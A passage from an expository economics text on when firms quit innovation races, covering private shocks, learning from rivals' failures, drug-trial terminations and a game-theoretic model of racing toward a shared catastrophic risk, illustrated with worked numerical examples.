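A profit of about 3 a round gives a firm a continuation value of 70. A firm that loses 2 a round has a continuation value of 58, so it stays 58 per cent of the time. It is only waiting for a better price and has no hope of outlasting anyone.

### Why private shocks look like randomising

Harsanyi's (1973) *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* gives the best-known justification for letting firms exit by chance. Suppose two identical firms must decide, once and at the same moment, whether to stay in a market. A firm that stays alone gets 80, each gets 30 if both stay, and a firm that closes gets 50. Each firm does better to close if the other is sure to stay, and to stay if the other is sure to close. The only equilibrium in which they behave alike has each leaving with probability 0.4, because staying is then worth $0.4 \times 80 + 0.6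 \times 30 = 50$, the same as closing.

Now suppose each firm's scrap value can fall anywhere between 40 and 60, and only the firm knows it. In equilibrium a firm closes if its scrap value is above 51.4, which happens with probability 0.43. As with the private exit dates in Levin's war of attrition, neither firm randomises, but each firm's decision looks random to its rival. If the range narrows to between 49 and 51, the probability becomes 0.404, and it approaches 0.4 as the range shrinks to zero. Harsanyi's theorem shows that in nearly all games with a finite number of choices, an equilibrium in which players randomise is the limit of equilibria in which they respond to small private shocks.

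The argument does not justify an exit probability that the modeller simply picks, because the 0.4 came from the payoffs and other payoffs would give another number. It also does not cover large shocks. Suppose firm A would be worth 120 alone, while firm B would still be worth 80. If scrap values barely vary, then in the equilibrium where either firm may leave, A leaves 40 per cent of the time and B 22 per cent. As in the war of attrition, the firm with more to gain is more likely to quit. If scrap values range from 0 to 100, A leaves 13 per cent of the time and B 64 per cent, so the wider spread reverses which firm usually survives.

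### Why modellers need the shocks anyway

A more practical reason is that without private shocks, some models have no solution that a computer can find. *Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (Ericson and Pakes, 1995) provides the standard framework for industries whose firms invest, enter and leave. Its firms explore uncertain opportunities and close if their prospects become poor enough. The solution is a Markov-perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the firms' current positions.

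Ulrich Doraszelski and Mark Satterthwaite pointed out in 2010 that such an equilibrium may require firms to randomise over entry and exit, which the usual algorithms can't handle. They added random, privately known scrap values and entry costs, and proved that an equilibrium then always exists in which each firm leaves when its scrap value exceeds a cut-off. They also extended Harsanyi's argument to show that these cut-off equilibria approach the randomised ones as the random variation in scrap values and entry costs shrinks to zero.

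A typical algorithm can fail to settle on an answer for the two identical firms. It starts from a guess, works out each firm's best reply, and uses that reply as the next guess. If it first guesses that both firms stay, the best reply is for both to close. The best reply to that is for both to stay, so the algorithm alternates between the two guesses forever. With scrap values between 0 and 100, the same procedure gives exit probabilities of 0, 0.70, 0.35, 0.53 and 0.44, and eventually settles at 0.47.

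But scrap values between 40 and 60 don't stop the cycling, and this simple procedure still doesn't find the equilibrium at 0.43. A modeller whose program won't converge is therefore tempted to widen the shocks until it does, but wider shocks changed the likely winner in the example with unequal firms.

### What the shape of the shock decides

Modellers often choose the distribution of the shocks because it makes the algebra easy. The usual choice, the type-1 extreme value distribution, gives a simple formula for the probability of each option. If staying and leaving each receive such a shock, the exit probability follows a logistic curve, which stays above zero however valuable the firm is. The table compares the exit probabilities from evenly spread scrap values with those from a logistic curve that matches them at continuation values of 50 and 70.

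| Continuation value | Exit probability, even spread from 0 to 100 | Exit probability, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 60% |
| 55 | 45% | 45% |
| 70 | 30% | 30% |
| 85 | 15% | 19% |
| 100 | 0% | 11% |
| 120 | 0% | 5% |

The two columns differ mainly for the leaders, so records of struggling firms would hardly distinguish them. A leader worth 120 never closes under the first assumption but has a 40 per cent chance of leaving within ten rounds under the second. Leaders matter most to the outcome of a race, but because they seldom close, the data provide the least evidence about them.

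The right exit probability depends on how often firms draw a new scrap value. If firms draw once a year and exit 30 per cent of the time, 70 per cent survive the year. If the modeller switches to monthly draws but keeps the 30 per cent, about 1 per cent survive the year. A monthly exit probability of 2.9 per cent keeps annual survival at 70 per cent.

Predicted exit also depends on whether firms draw a new scrap value every round or keep their first one. With a constant continuation value of 70, both models predict that 30 per cent of firms leave in the first round. Nobody leaves after that if firms keep their first draw, but if they draw again every round, 3 per cent remain after ten rounds.

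Another fault of a fixed exit rate is that it removes weak and strong firms alike. If an industry starts with equal numbers of each and all firms leave at a rate of 0.05 a year, the survivors after ten years are still half strong and half weak. If weak firms leave at 0.15 instead, 73 per cent of the survivors are strong. Hopenhayn (1992) is an influential model of an industry with this kind of selection. Its firms receive changing, firm-specific shocks to their productivity and close when productivity falls too low. The model can therefore explain why older firms differ from younger ones, which a fixed exit rate cannot do by itself.

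### How random exit shapes a whole population

Even so, a fixed exit rate leaves a recognisable mark on the sizes of firms. Suppose first that every firm grows at a steady rate $g$ and leaves at rate $\eta$. To reach $x$ times its starting size, a firm must survive for $\ln x / g$ years, and its chance of doing so is

$$e^{-\eta \ln x / g} = x^{-\eta/g}.$$

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in size divides the share of firms that reach that size by the same factor. If new firms enter at a constant rate, the formula also holds for the firms in business at any one time, because the number of survivors falls exponentially with age.

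Real growth is erratic. Reed, in *The Pareto, Zipf and other power laws*, considers quantities whose percentage growth is random and doesn't depend on their size, observed after an exponentially distributed time. Writing $\mu$ for the average growth rate and $\sigma$ for the size of the yearly fluctuations, and using $\eta$ for the rate at which the process stops, the exponent $\alpha$ of the upper tail solves

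$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\alpha^2 + \left(\mu - \tfrac12\sigma^2\right)\alpha - \eta = 0.$$

If the logarithm of size is as likely to rise as to fall, the middle term is zero and

$$\alpha = \frac{\sqrt{2\eta}}{\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma = 0.3$, doubling the exit rate has a large effect at the top:

| Exit rate | Exponent | Share of firms above 10 times starting size | Share above 100 times | Average size, in multiples of starting size |
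|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 4.4% | 0.39% | 10 |
| 0.10 | 1.49 | 1.6% | 0.05% | 1.8 |

(Reed remarks at the end that the exponents fall as the stopping rate rises, but his own equation makes them rise.)

The very large firms exist mostly because firms differ in age. If all firms were exactly 20 years old (the average age when $\eta$ is 0.05), only about 0.03 per cent would be more than 100 times their starting size, compared with 0.39 per cent in the table. Most of the difference comes from a few firms that happen to last much longer than 20 years.

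Simulations can go badly wrong at low exit rates. When $\eta$ is 0.045 or less in this example, the exponent is 1 or less and the average size is infinite. Although the logarithm of size has no drift, average size grows by $\sigma^2/2$, or 4.5 per cent a year, because gains in large firms outweigh equal percentage losses in small ones. A lower exit rate can't offset this growth. The average from any simulation will then depend on the largest firm it happened to produce, and will keep rising as the modeller adds more firms.

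The same mathematics gives the final gap in a two-firm race. Suppose the firms start level, the logarithm of each one's capability follows an independent random walk with $\sigma = 0.3$, and the race ends as soon as either leaves. The ratio of their capabilities fluctuates more than either capability does, but the race ends at twice the individual exit rate $\eta$. These two effects cancel, so the exponent is again $\sqrt{2\eta}/\sigma$. One firm is more than ten times as capable as the other at the end of 8.8 per cent of races when $\eta$ is 0.05, and of 3.2 per cent when it is 0.10. In half of those cases, the firm that quit was ahead.

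Reed finds power laws at both ends of the distributions of US men's earnings and of settlement sizes in 1998, as his theory predicts. This supports the general mechanism, though his data don't cover firms. We can also infer little about the exit rate from a power law, because an exit rate of 0.05 with fluctuations of 0.3 gives exactly the same exponent as one of 0.20 with fluctuations of 0.6.

### Estimating exit from the records of real industries

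One of two similar shops on the same street may close while the other stays open. A model without unobserved differences between firms may give that event a probability of zero, in which case observing it once is enough to reject the model. Adding random shocks or hidden costs gives such events a positive probability, so economists can estimate the rest of the model from data on closures.

Takahashi did this for American cinemas between 1949 and 1955. Fewer than one household in ten had a television in 1950, and almost 90 per cent did by 1960. The number of indoor cinemas fell by 35 per cent in ten years. As in Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each cinema's running cost is private and never changes, so chance plays a part only at the start. Television spread at different speeds in different places. Takahashi uses towns with a single cinema to estimate how falling demand affects closures without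 competition, and then infers how much longer cinemas held out when they had competitors.

Competition delayed cinemas' exit by 2.7 years on average, compared with the sequence of closures that would have maximized the industry's profits. Takahashi's 2013 working paper attributes 3.7 per cent of the delay, or about five weeks, to private information. The other 96.3 per cent arose because cinemas that still covered their own costs stayed open without considering the profits their rivals would gain if they closed. These gains can be large. Using another model of US cinemas, Abbring, Campbell and colleagues estimate in *Very Simple Markov-Perfect Industry Dynamics* (2018) that adding one cinema to a monopoly market nearly halves producers' surplus (revenue minus variable costs) per consumer.

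The 3.7 per cent depends on how fast the market was shrinking. When Takahashi held demand constant in a simulation, the delay from private information grew to more than a year. Waiting costs less when the market isn't shrinking, and the winner can benefit from its position for longer. In the median market, the combined delay cost 4.9 per cent of the profits that the cinemas could have earned.

Firms can leave an industry by merging as well as by closing. Igami and Uetake (2020), in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, study makers of hard disk drives, whose number fell from about a dozen to three in 20 years. Igami and Uetake (2015) report in an early draft that mergers became a dominant form of exit. In the model described in Igami and Uetake's (2016) draft, at most one firm moves in each period. It may close for good, improve its productivity, offer to merge with a rival or do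 nothing, and each option carries a random cost drawn from the extreme value distribution. The economists estimate the cost of each option from how often firms chose it and how much it would have earned them. If firms merge often for small gains, for instance, the estimated cost of merging is low.

The assumed distribution of shocks simplifies the computation, which matters because the computer must solve the game for 77,520 possible states of the industry in each of 360 periods, for every candidate set of costs. But the estimated costs depend on the assumed distribution, because a rare choice may reflect either a high cost or an unusual shock.

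A merger also affects a race differently from a closure, since it removes one competitor but may strengthen another. In the 2016 draft, the merged firm starts with the productivity of the better firm and may improve on it, because the merger combines engineering teams that have unwritten knowledge. A race model that deletes a departing firm along with everything it has learned would leave out this effect.

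## Letting firms quit because failures are bad news

The random shocks in the last few models gave firms reasons to close that had nothing to do with their projects. A run of failures gives a firm a different reason, because each failed attempt, whether its own or its rival's, makes it less likely that the project can succeed at all.

### When a lone firm should give up

Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its project is feasible. Each trial succeeds with probability 0.2 if the project is feasible and never succeeds otherwise. The discovery is worth 100 and a trial costs 4.

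A feasible project fails a trial 80 per cent of the time and an infeasible one always fails, so each failure multiplies the odds of feasibility by 0.8. The odds start at one to one, and after $n$ failures the firm's belief that the project is feasible is

$$b_n = \frac{0.8^n}{1+0.8^n}.$$

Another trial is worth $0.2 \times 100 \times b_n$ on average, which covers the cost of 4 as long as the belief $b_n$ is above 0.2. After six failures the belief is 0.208 and a trial is worth 4.15. After seven it is 0.173 and a trial is worth 3.47, so the firm quits. It has no reason to continue at a loss to learn more, because the only good news would be the discovery itself.

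Evidence arrives twice as fast when a rival is working on the same idea. The table shows the belief after each round if each firm makes one trial per round.

| Failures per firm | One firm alone | Two firms that see each other's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 44% | 39% |
| 2 | 39% | 29% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 29% | 14% |
| 5 | 25% | |
| 6 | 21% | |
| 7 | 17% | |

If we ignore rivalry for the prize, two firms have enough evidence to quit after four rounds. With rivalry, if a coin toss decides who gets the prize when both succeed in the same round, a trial against an active rival is worth only 18 times the belief. After three rounds that is 3.74, which is less than the cost of a trial, while a firm left alone would expect 4.15, which is more. Only one firm can therefore profitably try in the fourth round, and each would like the other to leave.

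Quitting after a fixed number of losses makes more sense here than when a loss was a round won by the rival. The rule seemed crude in that case because it ignored the firm's own wins, but here one success ends the race, so there are no wins to ignore. The prize, the cost and the firm's beliefs determine the right number. Doubling the prize raises it only from seven failures to ten. If the chance of success in a feasible project is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the firm quits after four, even though each failure is then weaker evidence that the project is infeasible.

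The starting belief matters more. A firm that begins at 30 per cent quits after three failures, while one that begins at 80 per cent quits after 13. Scattered exit dates may therefore reflect differences in initial optimism rather than chance. The firms that last longest will tend to be those that started out most optimistic.

### What a rival's exit reveals

Firms usually know something about a project that their rivals don't, such as the result of an early experiment. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) study two firms racing for one prize, each with a private signal of how promising the project is. A firm that quits can't return, and its rival sees it leave. Each firm pays a running cost while it stays and grows more pessimistic as time passes without a discovery.

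In the equilibria they analyse, a firm with a better signal stays longer. This lets each firm draw conclusions from the other's behaviour:

1. While the rival is still racing, the firm knows only that the rival's signal was good enough to keep it in until now. The signal might be much better than that, so the rival's presence is encouraging.
2. When the rival leaves, the date of its exit reveals its signal exactly. That signal turns out to be the worst one consistent with having stayed so long, and the firm's belief drops suddenly.
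3. A firm that was planning to leave soon anyway now leaves at once, and wishes it had left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.
4. A firm that was planning to stay much longer carries on. In that case it is the rival that regrets its decision, because it left without knowing how good the survivor's signal was.

To illustrate the curse, suppose that in the project above firm A pays 5 per trial and firm B pays 4. B has also run a private test, which comes out badly for 24 per cent of feasible projects and 80 per cent of infeasible ones. If the test comes out badly, B puts the chance that the project is feasible at 23 per cent. A trial against an active rival is then worth 4.15 to B, slightly more than it costs, so B makes one. A doesn't know the result, so it still puts the chance at 50 per cent and also makes a trial. Both trials fail. B's estimate falls to 16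 per cent and it leaves. A infers that the test went badly, because B would otherwise have stayed, and leaves too.

If A had seen the test result, it would not have started, because a trial would have cost it 5 and been worth only 4.15. B would have run one trial alone and then quit. Secrecy therefore doubled the amount of research and made two firms with different costs quit at the same time.

Moscarini and Squintani propose that outsiders can detect firms' private information by looking for simultaneous exits. If firms' signals are public, firms with different costs almost always leave at different times, so a simultaneous exit suggests that each was relying on the other's presence. They point to the "fifth generation" computers that teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the European programme ESPRIT began to develop in the 1980s and gave up in the early 1990s. The case is only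 suggestive, because the few machines the teams produced also failed commercially, and every team could see that.

In a symmetric war of attrition, a rival that hasn't left is bad news. In this race, the rival's persistence is good news about the project and doesn't reduce the firm's own chance of making the discovery in the next moment, so firms hold out much longer. A rival's departure makes the survivor stay in a war of attrition, but in this race it may make the survivor quit. A modeller who takes an exit rate from one contest and uses it in the other will therefore get the response to a departure backwards.

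### When the better-informed firm wins less often

Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Startups and Upstarts*, compare an established firm with a startup that is identical except that its signal is less reliable. They find an equilibrium in which the startup wins more often and earns more than the established firm.

Suppose again that the project has a 50 per cent chance of being feasible and that a firm stops once it puts that chance at 20 per cent, but that research is now continuous. The established firm's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the startup's 60 per cent.

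| Established firm's signal | Startup's signal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | both stay for a long time and leave together |
| good | bad | the startup leaves first and the established firm follows at once |
| bad | good | the established firm never starts and the startup works alone for a while |
| bad | bad | neither goes ahead |

The firms have equal chances of winning in every row except the third. There, the combined evidence gives the project a 27 per cent chance of being feasible, which is high enough for the startup to try alone until its belief falls to 20 per cent. If the project is feasible, this attempt succeeds one time in three. Over all cases, the startup wins 20.8 per cent of the time and the established firm 18.8 per cent. In the remaining cases nobody makes the discovery.

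The startup gains because it can learn the established firm's signal just by seeing whether that firm goes ahead. The established firm could learn the startup's signal only by waiting until the point when a startup with a bad signal would leave. By then so much research would have failed that an established firm with a bad signal of its own would give the project only about a 3 per cent chance, even if the startup's signal proved to be good. An established firm with a bad signal therefore does better to trust it and stay out.

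This result holds under fairly narrow conditions. The startup has a strict advantage only if its good signal is strong enough to make the project worth trying despite the established firm's bad one. If the startup knows nothing, or the established firm knows everything, the two do equally well. The equilibrium that favors the startup is the only one when the startup's information is much poorer than the established firm's. When the signals are nearly equal in quality, there is also a mirror-image equilibrium in which the established firm has the advantage.

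The startup's advantage also depends on each firm seeing when the other quits. When Awaya and Krishna solve the same race with hidden exits, neither firm can learn from the other, and the better-informed firm earns more. Even in the equilibrium that favours the startup, each firm's profit rises with the quality of its own signal, so the established firm would earn less if it sacked its experienced researchers.

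The startup in the example continues with a project that the experts have dropped because, after taking their view into account, it still finds the project worth a limited try. Awaya and Krishna suggest that this persistence could look like overconfidence to an outsider.

### When a rival's success is good news

If the project has several stages, a rival's progress can also be evidence that it is feasible. When feasibility is not in doubt, a firm that falls a breakthrough behind might quit simply because its rival is ahead. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) adds doubt about feasibility. One firm's first-stage breakthrough then proves to both firms that the project is feasible, so the race becomes more promising even though the lagging firm's position in it is worse.

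Their example is superconductivity. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported it in ceramics at 35 degrees above absolute zero, a temperature at which physicists had thought it impossible. Hundreds of scientists rushed to join the search, especially after another group reported it at around 90 degrees.

Whether the laggard stays depends on the value of the prize. In the model, it stays if the prize $v$ exceeds

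$$\frac{2c}{p(2-p)} + \frac{2c}{p(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is the cost of a trial and $p$ the chance that it succeeds in a feasible project. With a cost of 4 and a chance of 0.2, the threshold is 72.2. If the prize is 60, the laggard leaves when its rival makes the breakthrough. If the prize is 100, it stays and tries to catch up.

Oddly, this means a small rise in the prize can end research toward the first breakthrough that would otherwise have continued. When the prize is 72, the firm that succeeds first will have no competitor in the second stage, and the firms keep trying until their belief falls to 38 per cent. When the prize is 73, the other firm will compete in the second stage, so the first breakthrough is worth less and both firms give up at 49 per cent. If they started at 50 per cent, they would stop almost immediately.

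In this model, a firm that has stopped can rejoin, and will do so once another firm has shown that the project can work. Each firm therefore has an incentive to let the other pay for the early research. This free-riding would disappear if exit were final, as it is in the models of Moscarini and Squintani and of Awaya and Krishna.

### When results arrive late

In all these models a firm learns the result of a trial immediately. Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, study a race with delayed results. They note that a new drug takes a median of 7.3 years to go from its first human trial to approval. In their model investors arrive one after another, each decides once how much to invest, and only the first success pays. Everyone can see past investments and the results so far.

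If news of a success arrives without delay, investors put in all they have until their shared belief reaches a threshold, then stop for good. A delay adds the risk that somebody has already succeeded and the others don't know yet.

Suppose that investors with the same numbers as the lone firm decide in turn whether to start one trial each, and that results take a long time. The first investor starts, since its trial is worth 10. The second must allow for a 20 per cent chance that, if the project is feasible, the first has already succeeded, so its trial is worth 8. The third, fourth and fifth trials are worth 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1. The sixth would be worth 3.3, less than the cost, so nobody starts it.

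Then all five trials fail. The belief has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent, but no earlier trial is outstanding and a new one is worth 4.9. One investor starts a trial, and the next finds that another is again worth slightly too little. The first investor's trial fails, one more investor starts a trial, and research ends when that fails too. The investors have made seven trials, as the lone firm did, but in batches of five, one and one. Those who invested after the break were more pessimistic than those who had declined to invest before it.

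Klein and colleagues find that investment breaks occur when the delay is long, and become longer and more frequent as the delay increases. With a short delay, investment declines gradually. The breaks still occur if investors are unsure how long the delay is. They disappear if the cost of investing rises more than proportionally with the amount invested, although investment may still go up and down.

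Klein and colleagues cite data from 1968 to 2020 showing that US firms' research spending comes in bursts. Their model offers one explanation, but other causes, such as occasional large purchases of equipment, could also produce this pattern. The practical danger in using an exit rule is mistaking a pause for an exit. In the example, an observer who decided that the project was over when the sixth investor declined would have missed the last two trials.

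### What drug developers do when a competitor gives up

Drug development is a good test of these ideas because companies must disclose a great deal about their trials. In 2018, Incyte announced that its cancer drug, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure. Bristol-Myers ended three trials of another IDO drug, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

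*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examines whether companies generally behave this way. It follows about 10,600 projects between 1997 and 2014, each pairing a drug with a disease. All had reached phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients. Krieger compares projects with a competitor that had failed in the past two quarters to projects of the same age in the same disease area that had no such recent failure.

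A competitor's failure could encourage a company to continue, because it leaves more of the market to the survivors, or to quit, because it may be a warning about the science. Krieger separates these effects by sorting competitors according to whether they targeted the same disease and whether they used the same biological mechanism.

| The competitor that failed had | Effect on a project's exit rate |
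|---|---|
| the same disease and the same mechanism | more than doubled |
| a different disease but the same mechanism | up by about 18% |
| the same disease but a different mechanism | no clear change |

The warning from a competitor's failure outweighs the extra room it leaves in the market. When the failed drug used a different mechanism, which gives little warning, companies became less likely to quit only if they had few competitors. Companies responded less to every kind of news when their projects were in the final stage of trials, as expected if they rely more on their own data once they have more.

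Companies stopped an average of 1.2 per cent of projects each quarter, so even when the closest competitor's failure doubles that rate, only about one project in twenty ends within the next half-year. A model in which every rival leaves as soon as one does would greatly exaggerate what happened in this industry.

The main doubt is whether companies react to the news at all. Two drugs with the same mechanism may both fail because the mechanism doesn't work, with each company learning this from its own trial. If so, one might expect exits to rise in the three quarters before a competitor's failure, but Krieger finds no such rise, and several other checks point the same way. These results make shared failure a less likely explanation, though they can't exclude it in every case. Krieger estimates that without learning from competitors, companies would have run 1,683 more project-quarters of phase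 II trials, an increase of 3.7 per cent, involving more than two billion dollars.

### Giving up too early and too late

Anyone who quits after a run of failures will sometimes abandon a project that would have worked. The lone firm in the first example gives up on 21 per cent of feasible projects. Stopping is still the right choice for the firm, because it expects further trials to cost more than they would return. But if the discovery is worth 200 to society and the firm can capture only half of that, it stops after seven failures when society would be better off if it continued to ten. Those three extra trials would succeed on just under half of the feasible projects it abandons.

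Free-riding makes this worse. In Dosis and Muthoo's two-stage race with a prize of 100, firms stop when their belief falls to 32 per cent, whereas a planner running one project at a time would continue until it fell to 25 per cent.

Firms can also read too much into each other's failures. The calculation that two firms should quit after four rounds assumes that either both can succeed or neither can. If they are pursuing separate ideas, the rival's failures carry no information. Each firm's own four failures leave its belief at 29 per cent, and another trial is worth 5.8. Krieger points out that drugs with the same mechanism are rarely copies of each other, and that small chemical differences can greatly change how well they work or how harmful they are. If every firm takes the first failure as proof that the whole approach is bad, they will all quit without finding out whether another version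 would have worked.

Secrecy can keep firms trying for longer. Two firms that don't know about each other will each make seven trials, 14 in all, when eight failures would have been enough to stop both. Hiding only the failures has less effect, because a firm that knows its rival is at work and has heard of no discovery can infer that the rival has failed so far. But it can't infer how promising the rival thought the project was to begin with.

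Moscarini and Squintani work out how this affects the total time two firms spend in the race if no discovery comes, compared with a race where both signals are public. In an example with particular distributions, the total is longer when the survivor's curse makes the firms leave together. It is shorter when the more efficient firm has a much worse signal and leaves first, because the remaining firm has higher costs and gives up sooner. The total is the same when the less efficient firm leaves first and the other carries on.

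Awaya and Krishna find too much research overall in their model. When both signals are bad, the established firm may carry on for a while because it doesn't know the startup's signal, and the startup stays until it sees the established firm leave. If the firms pooled what they knew, they would stop sooner. But Awaya and Krishna judge the amount of research by the firms' combined profit, which leaves out any public gain from a discovery. If that gain is large, the extra research from secrecy may be worth having, and a rule that forced firms to publish their early results could end some projects too soon.

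## Adding a disaster that would end the race for everyone

In the races discussed so far, a firm that left could lose no more than what it had already spent, plus any harm from its rival's victory. Fudenberg and Koh remove that limit in *Racing to Ruin* (August 2026).

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed. The risk of disaster at any moment depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies and lasts until both firms have stopped for good, so a firm that stops alone remains in danger. It also earns less as its rival pulls ahead.

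### How far the firms go when each can see the other stop

Suppose the two firms share a market, and measure technology in years of full-speed work. Firm $i$, at level $x_i$, receives the share

$$s_i = \frac{e^{\gamma x_i}}{e^{\gamma x_1}+e^{\gamma x_2}}$$

of a prize that grows with its own technology at rate $\beta$. The hazard starts at $\lambda_0$ and grows at rate $\kappa$. Fudenberg and Koh call this a score contest. Take $\beta = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.4$, so that a firm one year ahead of its rival has 73 per cent of the market.

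When the firms are level, further work raises a firm's profit at a rate of $\beta + \gamma/2 = 0.8$ a year. The 0.3 comes from a more valuable product, and the 0.5 comes from taking customers from the rival. The hazard reaches 0.8 when

$$0.2\,e^{0.4t} = 0.8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\ln 4}{0.4} = 2.5\ln 4 = 3.47 \text{ years}.$$

No equilibrium takes the technology past this ceiling if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. Suppose firm A stops at 3.47 years. Its technology is now frozen, which is the best case for firm B. Even then, B's gain from another month of work is too small to justify the risk, because the gain shrinks as B pulls ahead and the hazard keeps rising. B therefore stops too. A can foresee this, so it knows that stopping will end the danger for both firms. If A carried on instead, it would be worse off even if B stood still, and B would actually keep working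 too.

Stopping much earlier would lower a developer's expected profit, because its rival would carry on. If A stopped after 1.5 years, B would continue until 2.56 years. The chance of a disaster by then would be 59 per cent, lower than if both went on to the ceiling, but A would have 26 per cent of the market instead of half. A's expected profit, discounted at 10 per cent a year, would be 37 per cent lower than if it had stayed in until 3.47 years.

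The frontier also has a lower bound. Assuming a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own, the last firm to stop has at least as much to gain from continuing as a monopolist (a firm whose rival never began). In the score contest a monopolist stops after 1.91 years, so the frontier ends up between 1.91 and 3.47 in every equilibrium.

With these numbers the firms always go to the ceiling together. Fudenberg and Koh find that when market share depends more steeply on technology, with $\gamma$ above about 1.8, one firm stops early and accepts a small share. Its rival, already far ahead, has few customers left to win and stops sooner than it would have in a close race.

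Competition takes the firms to a point between the floor and the ceiling, both of which lie beyond where they would stop if they could bind themselves to a common limit. Two firms that advance together each keep half the market, so their progress raises profits by only 0.3 a year. They would want to stop when the hazard reached 0.3.

| Stopping point | Years of work | Chance of a disaster by then |
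|---|---|---|
| Common limit the firms would choose together | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor (monopolist) | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling (rival treated as frozen) | 3.47 | 78% |

A promise to stop at 1.01 years would not hold by itself, because if B kept it, A would carry on alone to 2.34 years. If both firms race to the ceiling, each expects 31 per cent less profit than under the common limit, and 27 per cent less than if neither had started.

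When the technology is more dangerous, these firms abandon it soon enough that a disaster becomes less likely. If the hazard starts at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling falls to 1.73 years, and the chance of a disaster by that point falls from 78 to 63 per cent.

Unlike in the patent races, the size of the prize has no effect here. A firm compares a percentage gain in profit with the chance of losing all of it, so doubling every profit doesn't change the stopping points. A larger market can even make firms stop earlier. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two firms whose technology lowers their production costs, raising the price at which customers stop buying from 5 to 7 lowers the floor from 0.51 to 0.22 and the ceiling from 0.59 to 0.25. Firms in the larger market already earn comfortable margins, so cheaper production adds proportionally less to their profits.

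### When a stop takes time to notice

The ceiling holds because each firm responds immediately when its rival stops. Suppose instead that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag, and let $\omega$ be the detection rate, the probability per unit of time that the news arrives. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average lag of two years. Until the news arrives, the firm can't tell whether its rival is still racing.

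Fudenberg and Koh work out an example in which only the lag keeps the firms racing. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate $a = 0.5$ a year, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate $b = 0.25$. The hazard is constant at $\lambda = 1$ a year and the discount rate is $r = 0.1$. Since $a < \lambda$, both firms would stop on the first day if each could see the other stop.

The table gives a firm's expected profit, in multiples of its current yearly profit, when the detection rate is 0.5.

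| What happens | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| The rival has already stopped, and the firm races on until it finds out | 5.45 |
| The firm stops first, and the rival stops when it finds out | 3.24 |
| Both race until a disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, and the rival never does | 0.74 |

Suppose A expects B to race until it learns that A has stopped. If A also races, its expected value is 1.18. If A stops, it gives up its own growth, loses customers to B and remains exposed to the disaster until B finds out. With a detection rate of 0.05, which means an average lag of 20 years, A's expected value from stopping is 1.07, so A does better to race. B reasons in the same way, so both race until a disaster occurs, although each would be worth more than eight times as much if both stopped.

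Stopping first becomes worthwhile when the detection rate exceeds

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\,a}{\lambda - a + b} = \frac{0.1\times0.5}{1-0.5+0.25} = \frac{1}{15}.$$

At that rate there is one chance in 16 that the news reaches B before the disaster does. This is enough because a successful stop is worth much more than racing. A higher hazard makes it easier to stop because it lowers the value of racing forever. If the hazard doubles to 2, the critical rate falls to 1/35.

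When news arrives more slowly than the critical rate, the firms are no longer guaranteed to stop, and racing forever is one possible equilibrium. Stopping on the first day is another, since each firm still does best to stop then if it expects the other to. Which outcome they get depends on what they expect of each other.

Above the critical rate, the race ends in finite time in every equilibrium. Each firm would still rather stop second, because the second firm keeps growing until it learns that the first has stopped. The race becomes a war of attrition with the added risk that a disaster destroys both firms while they wait. Ending in finite time doesn't make a disaster unlikely. At a detection rate of 0.5, if one firm stops and the other continues until it finds out, a disaster happens before it finds out two times in three.

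Very fast detection keeps the overshoot small. With a detection rate of 10 a year, stopping first is worth 8.90 and stopping second 9.53, so a firm gains little by waiting, while each further year of joint racing still does the firms just as much harm. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is very fast, the frontier passes the ceiling by an average amount of the same order as the lag. Their general proof is conservative, and in this example it limits the overshoot only when the detection rate is above about 18 a year, which means an average lag of less than three weeks. At a rate of 100 a year, it shows that the firms race on average at most about nine weeks longer than they should. For rates between 1/15 and 18 a year, the proof for this example still guarantees that the firms stop, but gives no limit on how long they take.

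### A rival that may never stop

So far, each firm has been sure that the other would stop if stopping were in its interest. Now suppose each firm is one of two types. With probability $p$ it is rational in this sense, and otherwise it never stops. Each firm knows only its own type.

In Levin's war of attrition, a firm that is sure its rival is stubborn leaves immediately, because it has no prize left to wait for. With the disaster added, the same firm compares 0.74 with 1.18 and keeps racing, because the danger continues whether or not it stops, and stopping would only lose it customers.

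Rational firms can stop in two ways, and the table shows how much trust each way requires when the detection rate is 0.5.

They can stop together on the first day. If B is rational, A gains $10 - 5.45 = 4.55$ by stopping with it instead of racing on until A learns that B has stopped. If B never stops, A loses $1.18 - 0.74 = 0.44$. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$4.55\,p \ge 0.44\,(1-p),$$

or when $p$ is at least about 8.7 per cent.

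Alternatively, A can stop first and hope that B stops when it hears the news. If B is rational, A gains $3.24 - 1.18 = 2.07$; otherwise A loses the same 0.44. Stopping first is worthwhile for A only if $p$ is at least 17.4 per cent.

Fudenberg and Koh use these two thresholds to describe every equilibrium:

- If $p$ is below 8.7 per cent, rational firms never stop and a disaster is certain.
- If $p$ is between 8.7 and 17.4 per cent, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other.
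- If $p$ is above 17.4 per cent, endless racing can't be certain any longer. The probability that two rational firms both race forever is at most $(0.211/\ell)^2$, where $\ell = p/(1-p)$ is the odds that a firm is rational. At $p = 30$ per cent that limit is 24 per cent, and at 50 per cent it is 4.4 per cent.

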